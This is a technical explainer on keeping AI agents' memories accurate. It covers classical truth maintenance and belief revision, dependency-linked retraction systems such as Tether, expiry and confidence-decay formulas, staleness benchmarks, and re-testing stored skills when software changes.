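A record of the reasons for each memory becomes useful when one of those reasons fails. For example, if the network's log shows that the connection was down when the deployment agent's first upload failed, the agent should stop relying on the lesson "uploads need the --legacy flag" and on anything it built on that lesson, such as an upload script. Retraction means ceasing to rely on an entry because its support has failed, whether or not the entry is deleted. Researchers developed methods for this in formal reasoning programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Retraction is harder with agents' memories because often nobody has recorded which entries depend on which.

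### Doyle's labels

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) kept track of which conclusions still held as a separate program reported its inferences. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that the system labels each belief *in* if the program believes it and *out* if it doesn't. A belief's justifications name other beliefs that must be *in*, and sometimes beliefs that must be *out*. The belief is *in* if at least one of its justifications is satisfied. *Out* means that the program has no sufficient reason to hold the belief, not that the belief is false.

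Here are four beliefs from the upload example.

| Belief | Justification | Label at first | Label after the network log arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. One upload failed without the flag and the next succeeded with it | Observed | in | in |
| B. The network was down during the first upload | None at first, then the log | out | in |
| C. Uploads need `--legacy` | A is in and B is out | in | out |
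| D. The nightly script must use `--legacy` | C is in | in | out |

When the log arrives, B gets a justification and becomes *in*. C's only justification requires B to be *out*, so C becomes *out*, and D becomes *out* as a result. A stays *in* because the two uploads did happen as recorded.

The system deletes nothing. If the log turns out to come from a different network, B loses its justification, and the same procedure brings back C and D. If C had a second justification, such as a vendor's notice requiring the flag, C and D would have stayed *in*.

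Circular support needs a special rule. Suppose the agent also records D as a reason for C, because a script that uses the flag looks like evidence that uploads need it. After the log arrives, C and D could each be the other's only justification. Doyle's system prevents this by requiring every belief to trace back to support outside the loop.

The system also handles contradictions. Suppose an upload succeeds without the flag, which contradicts C. The system looks for beliefs that hold only because something else is *out*, and withdraws one of them by adding a justification for a belief that had to be *out*. Here the only candidate is B, so the system would conclude that the network had been down. That might be wrong, since the server could have been restarting. The bad lesson goes *out* either way, but the system can only draw its new explanation from exceptions that someone thought to list.

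### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer found this awkward for diagnosing faults, where an engineer wants to compare several explanations. He also found it inefficient, because a belief might switch between *in* and *out* many times before the system settled.

His own version labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. Let N be the assumption that the network was working, M that the vendor's manual is current, and S that the nightly job uses the same kind of server. If the manual also calls for the flag, the lesson C follows from either N or M, so its label consists of the sets {N} and {M}. The script rule D depends on both C and S, so its label consists of {N, S} and {M, S}.

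To label a new conclusion, the system merges one set from each premise, in every possible combination. It then drops any merged set that contains a known contradiction or a smaller set already in the label.

When the network log arrives, the system records {N} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't all be true, and removes every set that contains N. C keeps {M} and D keeps {M, S}, so both are still supported. If the manual also turns out to be obsolete, both labels become empty. An operator can see from a label which assumptions would have to fail before a lesson lost its support. Two beliefs that rest only on each other never acquire a set of assumptions, so circular support isn't a problem here.

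With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets, but de Kleer considered the method practical even for 1,000 assumptions, because contradictions among a few assumptions usually rule out most combinations. However, if a justification was deleted outright and a recorded contradiction depended on it, the system might have to recompute every label. He recommended instead giving each inference that might need withdrawing its own extra assumption, which the program can later contradict. An agent's memory could do the same, with each lesson depending on an explicit entry such as "the comparison in run 418 was fair".

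### The AGM account of rational change

A separate line of research asked what any rational change of belief should look like, however a program carries it out. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, gave the best-known answer, now called AGM after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes all their logical consequences, and it describes three operations. Expansion, K + a, adds the sentence a. Contraction, K − a, gives up a. Revision, K * a, adds a and gives up whatever conflicts with it, so it amounts to a contraction followed by an expansion:

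K * a = (K − not-a) + a.

Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, survey the postulates that these operations must satisfy. The main ones for revision are:

- Success: the agent believes a afterwards.
- Consistency: the result contains no contradiction, unless a itself is contradictory.
- Inclusion: the result contains nothing that wouldn't follow from simply adding a to K.
- Vacuity: if a doesn't conflict with K, the agent gives up nothing.

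Two further postulates require the result to include all its logical consequences and to be the same for logically equivalent inputs. The list is based on the principle of minimal change, that an agent should give up no more than it has to.

The postulates leave open which beliefs to give up, as an example in the survey shows. An agent believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. Then it learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Dropping any one of the three beliefs removes the conflict. The 1985 paper introduced a construction in which the agent lists the largest subsets of its beliefs that avoid the conflict, selects the ones it prefers, and keeps the beliefs they share. Here there are three such subsets, each containing two of the three stated beliefs. If the agent prefers one subset, it loses one belief, but if it ranks the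 subsets equally, it loses all three because no belief appears in every subset. Minimal change therefore requires a ranking of beliefs, and the theory gives little guidance on where the ranking should come from.

Recovery is among the most debated postulates for contraction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*. It holds that an agent who gives up a belief and then readopts it should regain all its original beliefs. Suppose an agent believes that server 3 needs the flag, and therefore that some server does. It learns that its source was unreliable and gives up both beliefs. Later a good source reports that some server needs the flag, without naming one. Under recovery, the agent would also regain its belief about server 3, for which it still has no evidence.

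The more serious objection for agent memory is that AGM doesn't record why an agent holds a belief. Almeida and Casals note that once a sentence is in K, nothing distinguishes an original observation from a conclusion. In the upload example, an agent could give up the general lesson that uploads need the flag and consistently keep "the nightly script must use --legacy", because the rule doesn't logically imply the lesson. Minimal change even favours keeping the rule. Doyle's system would drop it because its reason has gone. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) calls this the foundations approach, in which an agent holds a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. Pollock and Gillies likewise argue in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that a theory of belief change must take account of the arguments behind beliefs.

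The success postulate is also a poor fit for agents because it would require them to believe any web page over what they already know. Later versions of the theory let an agent reject new information. Some also use a finite list of stated beliefs instead of the infinite set of everything those beliefs imply, and a finite list is closer to what an agent's memory contains.

### Recording dependencies as the agent writes

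Classical systems received every inference in a fixed form, but an agent's memory consists of sentences, and the link between two of them may appear only in a log that a user once pasted into a chat. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can capture such links. Its method, Tether, is for agents that publish things like software packages and datasets, and that remember which ones passed verification to avoid repeating the check.

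In one simulated history, a user pastes a list showing that a library uses a certain model and that the model is signed with a certain key. The agent checks all three, and they pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a security notice that revokes the key but doesn't mention the model or the library. After six more sessions, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memories were all true when it stored them, but when it searches its memory, it finds that the library passed and finds nothing about the key, so it publishes the library.

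Tether adds one field to each stored verdict, a list of the exact versions it depends on. The model that writes the memory fills in this field when it records the verdict, because the pasted list is usually still in its context. When the agent later retrieves a verdict, ordinary software follows these links through the entire store. If anything the verdict depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed, is unsettled or has a newer version, the agent sees the verdict marked as unsettled instead of passing and can check it again. Following the links takes less than a tenth of a millisecond and requires no model call.

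The FALLOUT benchmark uses 60 generated histories about software, research and manufacturing. These include 2,903 decisions on whether to publish an object, and in 1,364 of them the object failed because of something it depended on. The table shows results for GPT-6-luna, which was instructed to reuse what its memory had established. Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are published memory systems.

| Memory | Published despite an upstream failure (%) | Checks per object |
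|---|---|---|
| None, checks everything | 0 | 1.00 |
| Separate facts, without links | 61.9 | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2 | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7 | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, all verdicts discarded after any failure | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3 | 0.63 |

Adding links to the same kind of memory cut the share of failing objects published from 62% to 0.3%. The agent made 37% fewer checks than one that verified everything. A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe mainly because the agent didn't rely on them and rechecked most objects.

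Without links, the agent had trouble both finding evidence of a failure and reasoning from it. Wang and colleagues looked at cases where it relied on an outdated verdict without checking. It published 645 of 657 objects when its search had returned nothing about the failed component, and 199 of 318 when the search had returned something about the failure. Showing the entire store to both the agent and the model that wrote the memory reduced the share of upstream failures published, but only to 25%.

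The obvious alternative is to discard every verdict after any failure, which requires no links. This was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks, because the agent had to recheck nearly every unaffected object. The gap arose even though the test conditions favour this method, as the benchmark's failures come late and close together. When failures keep occurring, an agent that discards everything each time has little memory to reuse.

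Two variations suggest that software should handle the withdrawal without changing the stored verdict. In one, the agent received the upstream records and had to work out the consequences itself, and it published 2.6% of the objects with upstream failures. In the other, the system saved each withdrawal in memory, and the rate was 2.0%, apparently because the model updating the memory later mistook the saved withdrawals for results reported by a session.

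Recording links increased the tokens used for writing memory by 21%. Counting all the work of maintaining the memory, Tether uses fewer tokens than checking everything once a check takes more than about 5,400 tokens. This threshold falls towards 1,600 if the agent makes many more requests from the same history. Tether therefore suits a slow security scan but not a quick lookup.

### When the link and the verdict arrive apart

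These results depend on users stating a dependency in the same session as the verdict that is based on it. In a second set of 20 histories, some users stated the dependency in a separate session.

| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded (%) | Published despite an upstream failure, Tether (%) | The same, without links (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session as the verdict | 100 | 0.6 | 57.5 |
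| Earlier session | 84.0 | 9.4 | 58.9 |
| Later session | 65.8 | 22.1 | 62.5 |

The 22.1% figure is imprecise because it comes from few histories, but the cause is clearly missing links in Tether's records. The agent published 40 of 81 failing objects when a link between the object and the failure was missing, but only one of 370 when Tether had recorded every link.

If the user stated the dependency before the model stored the verdict, the model recorded the link if and only if its search returned that statement. If the dependency came later, the model had to add it to the stored verdict. Even with the verdict in view, it did so for only 162 of 236 links. The model had instructions to update a verdict when the verdict's standing changed, but a new dependency doesn't change that standing. Clearer instructions or storing each dependency as a separate entry might recover some of the missed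 links.

In these histories, discarding every verdict after a failure was safer than using Tether. The agent published none of the 451 objects with upstream failures, but it made 0.85 checks per object, compared with 0.60 with Tether. With A-Mem and Graphiti it published 2–3%, also better than with Tether, but only because it checked nearly everything. When told to trust its memory, it published 37% with A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should still verify everything if even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

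Long chains make missing links more damaging. If each link is missing with probability p, a chain of d links is broken with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ.

With 10% of links missing, a chain of three links is broken 27% of the time. The researchers also tested random deletion. When they deleted 5% of links, the agent published 5.8% of the objects that had upstream failures, and when they deleted 20%, it published 21.2%.

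The results also depend on which model writes the memory. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recorded nearly all the links and published 0.6% of these objects, compared with 20% without links. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a weaker model, published 30% with links and 78% without. But when an object had itself failed, Qwen did worse with Tether (24%) than without it (9%), because it more often left the object's own verdict marked as passing.

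### PACMI's four states

Tether shows the agent only that a verdict is unsettled, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, distinguish four states, listed here from most to least usable for a question about the present:

- Active: the agent can rely on the memory.
- Needs verification: something it rests on has changed.
- Historical only: the agent should use it mainly for questions about the past.
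- Superseded: newer evidence has replaced it.

Suppose an agent has stored three memories: a hotel has rooms on 10 January, the hotel is therefore suitable for a trip, and the agent has decided to book it. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, a model compares this news with the stored memories and marks the first as superseded. Fixed rules then mark any claim that memory supported as needing verification, and any decision that used the claim as historical. If several paths lead to the same memory, it gets the least usable of the resulting states.

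Oddly, the rules give the decision a less usable state than the claim it rests on, so the system sets the decision aside before anyone has checked whether the claim still holds.

PACMI keeps the original text of every memory, which helped it answer all 100 questions about the past correctly. A system that rewrote outdated memories got only 42 of them right.

The benchmark has 100 cases with three questions each. PACMI made three errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative, which was modelled on A-Mem. Most of the advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without it, PACMI made 50 errors instead of three on the 100 questions with such an assumption.

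Passing changes along the links contributed much less. Without it, errors rose from three to 11, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.057). The p-value implies that the two versions never failed on the same question. If passing changes along made no difference, the 14 errors would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time.

The test was also too easy to be conclusive. Each case had only six earlier memories, and the agent saw up to five entries at a time. These nearly always included the new evidence, so the agent could often work out the answer without knowing which older memories were affected. The cases also came with all the dependency links marked, and every memory downstream of the change was affected, so the benchmark couldn't show whether PACMI withdraws memories it should keep.

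*MemTX* (2026) and *MemoRepair* (2026) also need someone to supply the links, according to the Tether paper, and both need an explicit report of which record failed. *MemTX* stores beliefs through transactions, as a database does, and repairs the records derived from a belief when someone retracts it. *MemoRepair* formally describes how to repair what an agent derived from a source that has since become invalid. Either could do the repairs after Tether finds the affected verdicts, since Tether itself leaves any repair to a fresh check.

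### Withdrawing too little or too much

Links to unstated assumptions are the most likely to be missing. The deployment agent never wrote down that it assumed the network was working. Its lesson would link only to two uploads and a help text, none of which has failed, so the lesson would stay in place even after the network fault was reported. FALLOUT doesn't test this problem, because its users state every dependency outright. One remedy is to ask the model, when it writes a lesson, what else could explain the result, and to store each answer as an assumption. This would give the lesson something like the list of exceptions in Doyle's system, though only for explanations the model thinks of.

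A false link is less dangerous if the agent can easily check again. When Wang and colleagues added false links amounting to 20% of the real ones, the agent checked unaffected objects twice as often (0.30 checks per object instead of 0.15) but was no less safe. But an agent may need months of deals to confirm a negotiation lesson again, so withdrawing one by mistake could leave it without a good lesson all that time.

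Tether also withdraws some verdicts it could have kept. It treats any newer version of a component as a reason to check again, even if the object still uses the old version and the old version is sound. This affected 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct. A successful recheck doesn't clear the warning, so the agent has to check again each time it needs the verdict. Vague links could cause a similar problem. If every lesson about uploads rests on the entry "server 3 behaves normally", one restart would withdraw them all.

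Tether withdraws a verdict as soon as one thing it rests on fails. This is right for a library that needs all its components, but a memory with several independent reasons, such as a lesson confirmed by two separate experiments, should survive the failure of one. The store would have to record each set of reasons separately, as Doyle's and de Kleer's systems do.

Allowing a memory to rest on alternative reasons brings back the risk of circular support. The fifty successful uploads with `--legacy` could be counted as a second reason to keep the lesson, even though the agent used `--legacy` because of the lesson. If the store records which memories guided each run, software can detect this and discount those uploads. The same record would help keep the agent from relearning the lesson from its old logs.

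Retraction also can't begin until someone records the failure. Wang and colleagues replayed 24 real security advisories for software written in Go. When users forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, Tether's agent published none of the affected objects. When users only pasted an advisory while asking for something else, the model marked an affected version as failed for only one of 12 advisories, and the agent published about two thirds of the versions that the advisories covered. If nobody tells the deployment agent about a server upgrade, its links don't help, and only a fresh test or an expiry date would stop it from using the old rule.

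## Setting confidence decay and expiry dates

Expiry works even when the agent never learns that something has changed, but lessons that are still true also expire. An operator therefore has to decide what restarts the expiry period and what happens to a lesson when it expires.

### Four rules for one lesson

The table applies four rules to the false upload lesson, which the agent stored on 12 May and uses every week.

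| Rule | What keeps an entry in use | Effect on the upload lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 28 days | Nothing | Ends on 9 June |
| Lifetime renewed by use | Any use in the past 28 days | Never ends |
| Lifetime renewed by fresh confirmation | A new check that could have refuted it | Ends when a check succeeds without the flag, or on 9 June if nobody checks |
| Confidence that falls over time or moves with outcomes | A score above a cutoff | Depends on which outcomes count |

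Extending an entry's life each time an agent uses it also preserves errors that the agent uses often. *FadeMem* (2026) describes a memory system whose decay rates depend partly on how often the agent retrieves an entry, and the system reduced storage by 45%. This is a sensible way to save space because frequent use suggests that an entry is relevant, but frequent use doesn't show that the entry is true.

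GitHub Copilot has moved from the first rule towards the third. At launch in January 2026, GitHub said memories expire automatically after 28 days. In GitHub's current documentation, the limit applies only to unused entries, and the timer may reset when Copilot validates and uses one. Copilot validates facts about code by checking their citations. For a user's preferences, it "uses its best judgment", so a model's opinion may be enough to renew an entry. GitHub's A/B tests don't show whether 28 days is a good limit.

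### Putting numbers on age and outcomes

The usual formula for confidence decay is

w(t) = w₀ × 0.5^(t/H),

where w₀ is the starting confidence, t is the entry's age and H is the half-life, the time in which confidence halves. If the upload lesson starts at 0.6 with a half-life of 30 days, it falls to 0.3 after one month and 0.15 after two. An agent that ignores entries below 0.2 would stop using it after about 48 days. A half-life with a cutoff is therefore just a fixed lifetime in another form, unless something resets t or the agent also uses the number to rank entries.

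Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a more flexible curve as part of a framework called SSGM:

w(t) = exp(−(t/η)^κ).

Here t is the time since the last successful retrieval, η sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. With η at 60 days, κ = 1 gives exponential decay, which leaves 79% of the weight after two weeks and 14% after four months. With κ = 2, the figures are 95% and 2%, which suits facts that usually hold for a while and then change. The agent ignores or archives entries whose weight falls below a cutoff. But t resets to zero at each successful retrieval, so an error that is retrieved often can last indefinitely unless a retrieval counts as successful only when something confirms the entry.

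SSGM also checks new memories against protected core facts and periodically corrects the memory store using a permanent log. Lam and colleagues ran no experiments. They offer three hypotheses for others to test, none of which concerns the freshness cutoff. They also warn that strict checks could reject a real change, such as a user's new address.

Confidence can also follow outcomes, using the adjusted score from the negotiating agent's ledger:

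(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2).

Fifty successful uploads with `--legacy` would give the lesson a confidence of 51/52, or 98%, although the flag made no difference. Counting only uploads without the flag makes more sense, since a failure supports the lesson and a success counts against it. The original failure gives 2/3, or 67%, and three later successes without the flag lower that to 2/6, or 33%. Counts like these suit lessons about tendencies better than absolute claims, which a single counterexample refutes.

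The two methods work well together if the operator multiplies old counts by 0.5^(t/H). Suppose eight uploads without the flag failed before the March upgrade. Sixty days later, with a half-life of 30 days, they count as two failures, and the score has dropped from 90% to 75%. If two uploads without the flag then succeed, the score falls to 50%. Without decay, those two successes would only have lowered it from 90% to 75%. If no new evidence arrives, the score drifts towards 50%, which describes an old, unchecked claim better than a score near zero would.

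### How often to check again

An operator can also use the clock to schedule checks. Suppose a true entry goes stale at a rate of s per day, the agent uses it u times a day, each stale use costs h, and each check costs c. If the interval T between checks is short, the entry is stale with probability of about s × t after t days. Adding this up over the interval gives u × s × T²/2 stale uses. The average cost per day is then

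c/T + u × h × s × T/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + u × h × s/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c / (u × h × s)).

In an example with invented figures, a check costs $0.10, a stale use costs $2, and entries go stale at a rate of 1/180 a day. An entry used five times a day should be checked every 1.9 days, and one used every 20 days should be checked every 19 days. For the entry used five times a day, checks and stale uses together cost about 11 cents a day on that schedule, compared with about 74 cents a day if it is checked every 28 days.

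For rarely used entries, checking just before each use gives a lower daily total than the best schedule. The total is u × c, which is lower when u is below 2 × h × s/c. In the example, this applies to entries used less than about once every four and a half days.

The operator can estimate s, the rate at which entries go stale, from past checks. If 50 of 100 entries go stale over 90 days, the rate is 50/9,000, or 1/180 per entry per day. The estimate needn't be very accurate, because checking at twice or half the best interval raises the cost by only 25%.

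The formula assumes that entries go stale at a constant rate, that uses are evenly spread, that every stale use does the same harm, and that a check is always right and leads to an immediate correction. It also assumes that using a stale entry doesn't reveal the problem. If the upgraded servers reject `--legacy`, the first failed upload may reveal that the lesson is stale, and if they ignore the flag, h is close to zero. Scheduled checks matter most for entries that cause no visible error when they go stale, such as an old price that the agent keeps quoting to customers. A known upgrade is a reason to check immediately, even if no check is due.

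### Age is not falsity

If true entries go stale at a rate of 1/180 a day, about 86% are still true after 28 days, so a fixed 28-day lifetime would delete about six true entries for every stale one.

Deleting memories by mistake can do more harm than keeping stale ones. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) tested three models with memories labelled as current or outdated, removing those labelled outdated before the model answered. With perfect labels, this raised accuracy by 18.6 to 23.0 points compared with showing the model every memory. With half of the labels wrong, it lowered accuracy by about 18 points. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5 at a 20% error rate, deletion raised accuracy by 18.0 points when the errors kept stale facts, but by only 4.7 points when they removed current ones.

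An expiry rule makes fewer mistakes if it distinguishes between types of fact. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) uses half-lives ranging from four days for logistics to 19 days for facts about a person's identity. The half-life is only one part of a ranking score, so 19 days is less severe for identity facts than it may look. When a fact contains its own expiry date, such as "flight at 6 am tomorrow", the system uses that date instead of the entry's age.

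Mullick and Tüzün also prove that no score based only on age and similarity to the question can always rank entries correctly, because two entries can have the same age and similarity when later news has replaced only one of them. An alternative is to replace the old version when a new one arrives. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compares this with favouring recent entries on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for.

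| Method | Current fact ranked first (%) | Correct answers without dates, Qwen2.5-14B / GLM-4.6 (%) | Correct answers with dates shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by similarity | 46.4 | 55.8 / 61.1 | 95.9 / 95.7 |
| Put the newer of the top two first | 92.5 | 32.9 / 67.7 | 95.7 / 94.4 |
| Replace the old version | 97.2 | 97.9 / 97.4 | 97.9 / 97.0 |

Putting the newer fact first nearly doubled the retrieval score but made Qwen's answers much worse, because the old fact was still in the prompt. Showing the year beside each fact solved most of the problem with little overhead, provided the dates were right. Replacing old facts worked well only when the software could match statements about the same thing. When later statements used shortened names, replacement ranked the current fact first in only 16.9% of cases.

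Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how much a single obsolete fact reduces accuracy. Two Qwen models answered every question correctly when they saw the current fact with three unrelated ones. Replacing one unrelated fact with the obsolete version cut accuracy to 44.6% for the smaller model and 87.8% for the larger. The obsolete facts often matched common knowledge and the "current" ones were invented, which probably made the models more likely to give the old answers.

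### When the news is in the log but the agent misses it

Sometimes an agent has already received the information that makes a memory out of date. For example, a user might say they cycle to work every day and, months later, mention a broken leg. An expiry date set when the cycling memory was stored can't account for the injury, so the agent has to notice that the broken leg affects that memory.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, a benchmark from May 2026, test whether agents do. It has 400 such conflicts, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new information concerns the same attribute as the old memory. For example, someone who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in Portland. In the other half, the effect is indirect, as with the broken leg. Each conflict comes with three questions:

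- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a request with a false premise, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day
- a practical request, such as a commuting plan for the week.

The table averages the scores over both kinds of conflict.

| System | Direct question (%) | False premise (%) | Practical request (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
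| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Models that recognised an outdated belief when asked directly often accepted it when the user assumed it was true. LightMem's problem began when it stored the new information. Its search found the old memory in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

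CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, makes this judgement a separate step. When new information arrives, a model identifies what has changed and which other parts of the user's life the change could affect. It then searches for old memories in those areas and marks each one as still valid, stale, replaced or uncertain. When answering, the agent relies on active memories and treats stale ones as records of the past. While a point remains uncertain, the agent can't fall back on the old belief.

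The gain over plain GPT-4o-mini is very large, but the same team designed both the benchmark and the prototype. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes CUPMem as a prototype targeted at STALE rather than a general memory system. The May scores are also no longer the best available. In September, *TRACE* (2026) reported 90–91% with a Gemini model on two of its three groups of indirect conflicts.

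A broken leg heals, so the agent should probably restore the cycling memory after a few months. This is a reason to suspend such memories instead of deleting them.

### Rare warnings and inactive rules

Suppose the deployment agent learns that uploads during the yearly licence renewal can erase customer data. A 28-day limit on unused entries would delete this warning eleven months before the agent next needs it. At the staleness rate used above, the warning has a 13% chance of still being true after a year. If it would prevent a $5,000 loss, the expected saving is about $660, while a check costs 10 cents. An entry like this should therefore be checked rather than deleted when its lifetime ends.

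Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026) use a model to classify each memory by how quickly it should lose value. In *Caching for the Future*, they warn that a medical or safety-critical fact with the wrong label could disappear without anyone noticing, and they recommend an explicit retention policy for sensitive memories instead of relying on the classifier.

Another option is to ignore age and retire rules by their results. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, tried this with an agent that predicts five-day price movements for five large US stocks. After each batch of about 16 predictions, a model compares the agent's reasoning with and without its learned rules and records which rules helped or hurt, and under what conditions. The system deactivates a rule that keeps doing harm, but stores it with its record in case the conditions that suited it return.

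The agent learned from 2013–2016 data and predicted the direction of prices in 2017. It was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% without learned rules and 46.3% when it kept every rule active. A method that scored and rewrote rules without keeping their evidence reached 51.1%. The full system also learned which rules to prioritise and when to make no prediction, so the effect of retiring rules alone is unknown. The market mostly rose, but the comparison doesn't include a strategy of always predicting a rise.

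Cui and colleagues give old and new evidence equal weight. They suggest that discounting old evidence could help the agent adapt faster but might make it forget lessons from rare conditions. They didn't test this.

### Little evidence on expiry alone

Few experiments test expiry separately from other safeguards. The closest is by Xiong and colleagues, who tested two ways of deleting past runs stored by the health-records, driving and network-attack agents. One method deleted runs the agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period, and the other deleted runs that had often preceded poor results.

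| Check on results | Runs deleted | Health records (%) | Driving (%) | Network attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | None | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Known answers | Rarely retrieved | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Known answers | Poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Coarse model judgement | None | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Coarse model judgement | Rarely retrieved | 30.3 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| Coarse model judgement | Poor results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |

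Deleting rarely retrieved runs cut the memory by 60–85% and barely changed performance. Deleting runs based on their results helped all three agents when the check was reliable, but made two of them worse when the check was unreliable. The correct answers in these tasks didn't change over time, so the experiment measured the effect of clutter and bad examples, not of stale entries.

Studies of changing facts give mixed results for decay. In one version of Mullick and Tüzün's system, removing the type-specific half-lives lowered the pass rate from 73% to 66% and raised staleness from 8% to 16%. But in another test, they removed everything that depended on the type of fact, including these half-lives, and kept only replacement, event dates and explicit retractions. The share of correct answers didn't change significantly, though the share containing made-up or outdated claims rose from 12.0%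 to 24.2%. On BEAM, a benchmark from another team, the system answered 135 of 280 questions correctly with all its lifecycle rules switched off and 131 with them on. Much of the loss occurred because the system wrongly replaced facts that were still current.

Bhandari and colleagues' system scored 37.1% with decay and 35.8% without it, and it judged whether memories were stale equally well either way. Their main evidence for decay is a measure of how well the system handles time gaps it wasn't calibrated on. By their formula, a higher value means lower accuracy at the new gap relative to the gaps on either side, but they read a higher value as better. A plain language model given each memory's age and advice about which types go stale scored 67.2%.

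In *TEPA* (2026), favouring recent entries did worse than simply keeping everything, with 51.0% of answers correct against 58.3%. Replacing outdated facts reached 89.0%.

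## Re-testing, repairing and retiring stored skills

A stored skill can stop working without anyone editing it. Suppose the deployment agent has saved a script that uploads programs with `--legacy`, and a new version of the upload tool drops that option. The script stays in the library, and the agent keeps retrieving it. Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this silent staleness in *Repo2Skill-Evo*. They selected 105 software releases that made existing skills outdated. The median release invalidated 92 lines in a set of about 11 skills.

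In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced 84,200 skills on GitHub through about 751,000 changes. Most of the skills had received little maintenance, although the study included only those with more than three recorded changes. The skills that changed often were mainly complex ones written for a particular software project, so an operator should expect to re-test those most often.

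### When to re-test, and what to run

An operator should re-test a skill when software it uses has a new release or when an interface it relies on changes. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system that checks for interface changes every six hours by sending read-only requests to web services and comparing the structure of each response with the one on record. If a field has disappeared or changed type, the system flags that part of the skill for another check. It hides skills with confirmed failures from search until they pass again.

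A change of model is a reason to re-test the whole library, because the new model may follow the same instructions differently. According to *From Registry to Repository* (2026), maintainers of a skill written for one agent, such as Claude, spend much of their effort adapting it to other agents. Replacing a skill can also affect other skills. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) suggests re-testing skills trained alongside the replaced one. For stored skills, the closest equivalent is to re-test those the agent often loads with the replaced skill.

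The basic tool is a regression test, which re-runs cases that used to succeed. The operator can reuse the tests the skill passed to enter the library, add cases from later failures, and run them all in a clean environment.

The pass mark has to allow for chance failures. Suppose a healthy skill succeeds 90% of the time, and the operator investigates any skill that fails more than one of six test tasks. This rule flags about 11% of healthy skills. It misses 1% of skills whose success rate has dropped to 30%, and 23% of those that have dropped to 60%. Repeating the six tasks before starting a repair would clear most of the false alarms.

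### Finding what a skill depends on

Software changes constantly, and most changes don't affect a given skill. *SoK*, a February 2026 survey of agent skills, found that few systems looked for harmful changes before a skill failed. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built SkillGuard to do this.

SkillGuard first uses 15 groups of fixed patterns to search a skill for details such as web addresses, version numbers and command options. A language model then adds assumptions that appear only in ordinary prose, such as the expected format of a response. It labels each assumption operational if the skill needs it to work, and incidental if not. A skill typically yields 15 to 40 records, each with the assumption's type, role, value and source text. SkillGuard then checks only the operational assumptions.

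For the upload skill, the records might look like this:

| Text in the skill | Role | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The command uses `--legacy` | Operational | Does the current tool accept the option? |
| The script connects to server 3 | Operational | Does the address respond? |
| A comment mentions version 2.8 | Incidental | None |
| A note links to an old help page | Incidental | None |

If the help page moves, the operator gets no alarm. If the new upload tool drops `--legacy`, SkillGuard can report which assumption failed. But the check passes as long as the tool accepts the flag, even if uploads never needed it.

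The researchers tested this on DriftBench, their benchmark of 880 pairs of skills and possible changes. In 281 pairs, the change breaks an assumption. A model proposed 174 of these changes, and 107 came from software registries and changelogs. The remaining 599 pairs are controls, of which 49 contain no change, 300 change only the formatting, and 250 change a value that doesn't matter to the skill.

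| Method | Harmful changes found (%) | False-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for old values in the text | 30 | 0 |
| Check every address and version, whatever its role | 30 | 40 |
| Extract assumptions in a single model call | 45 | 0 |
| SkillGuard with its strongest model | 76 | 0 |
| Simulated trial runs | 100 | 0 |

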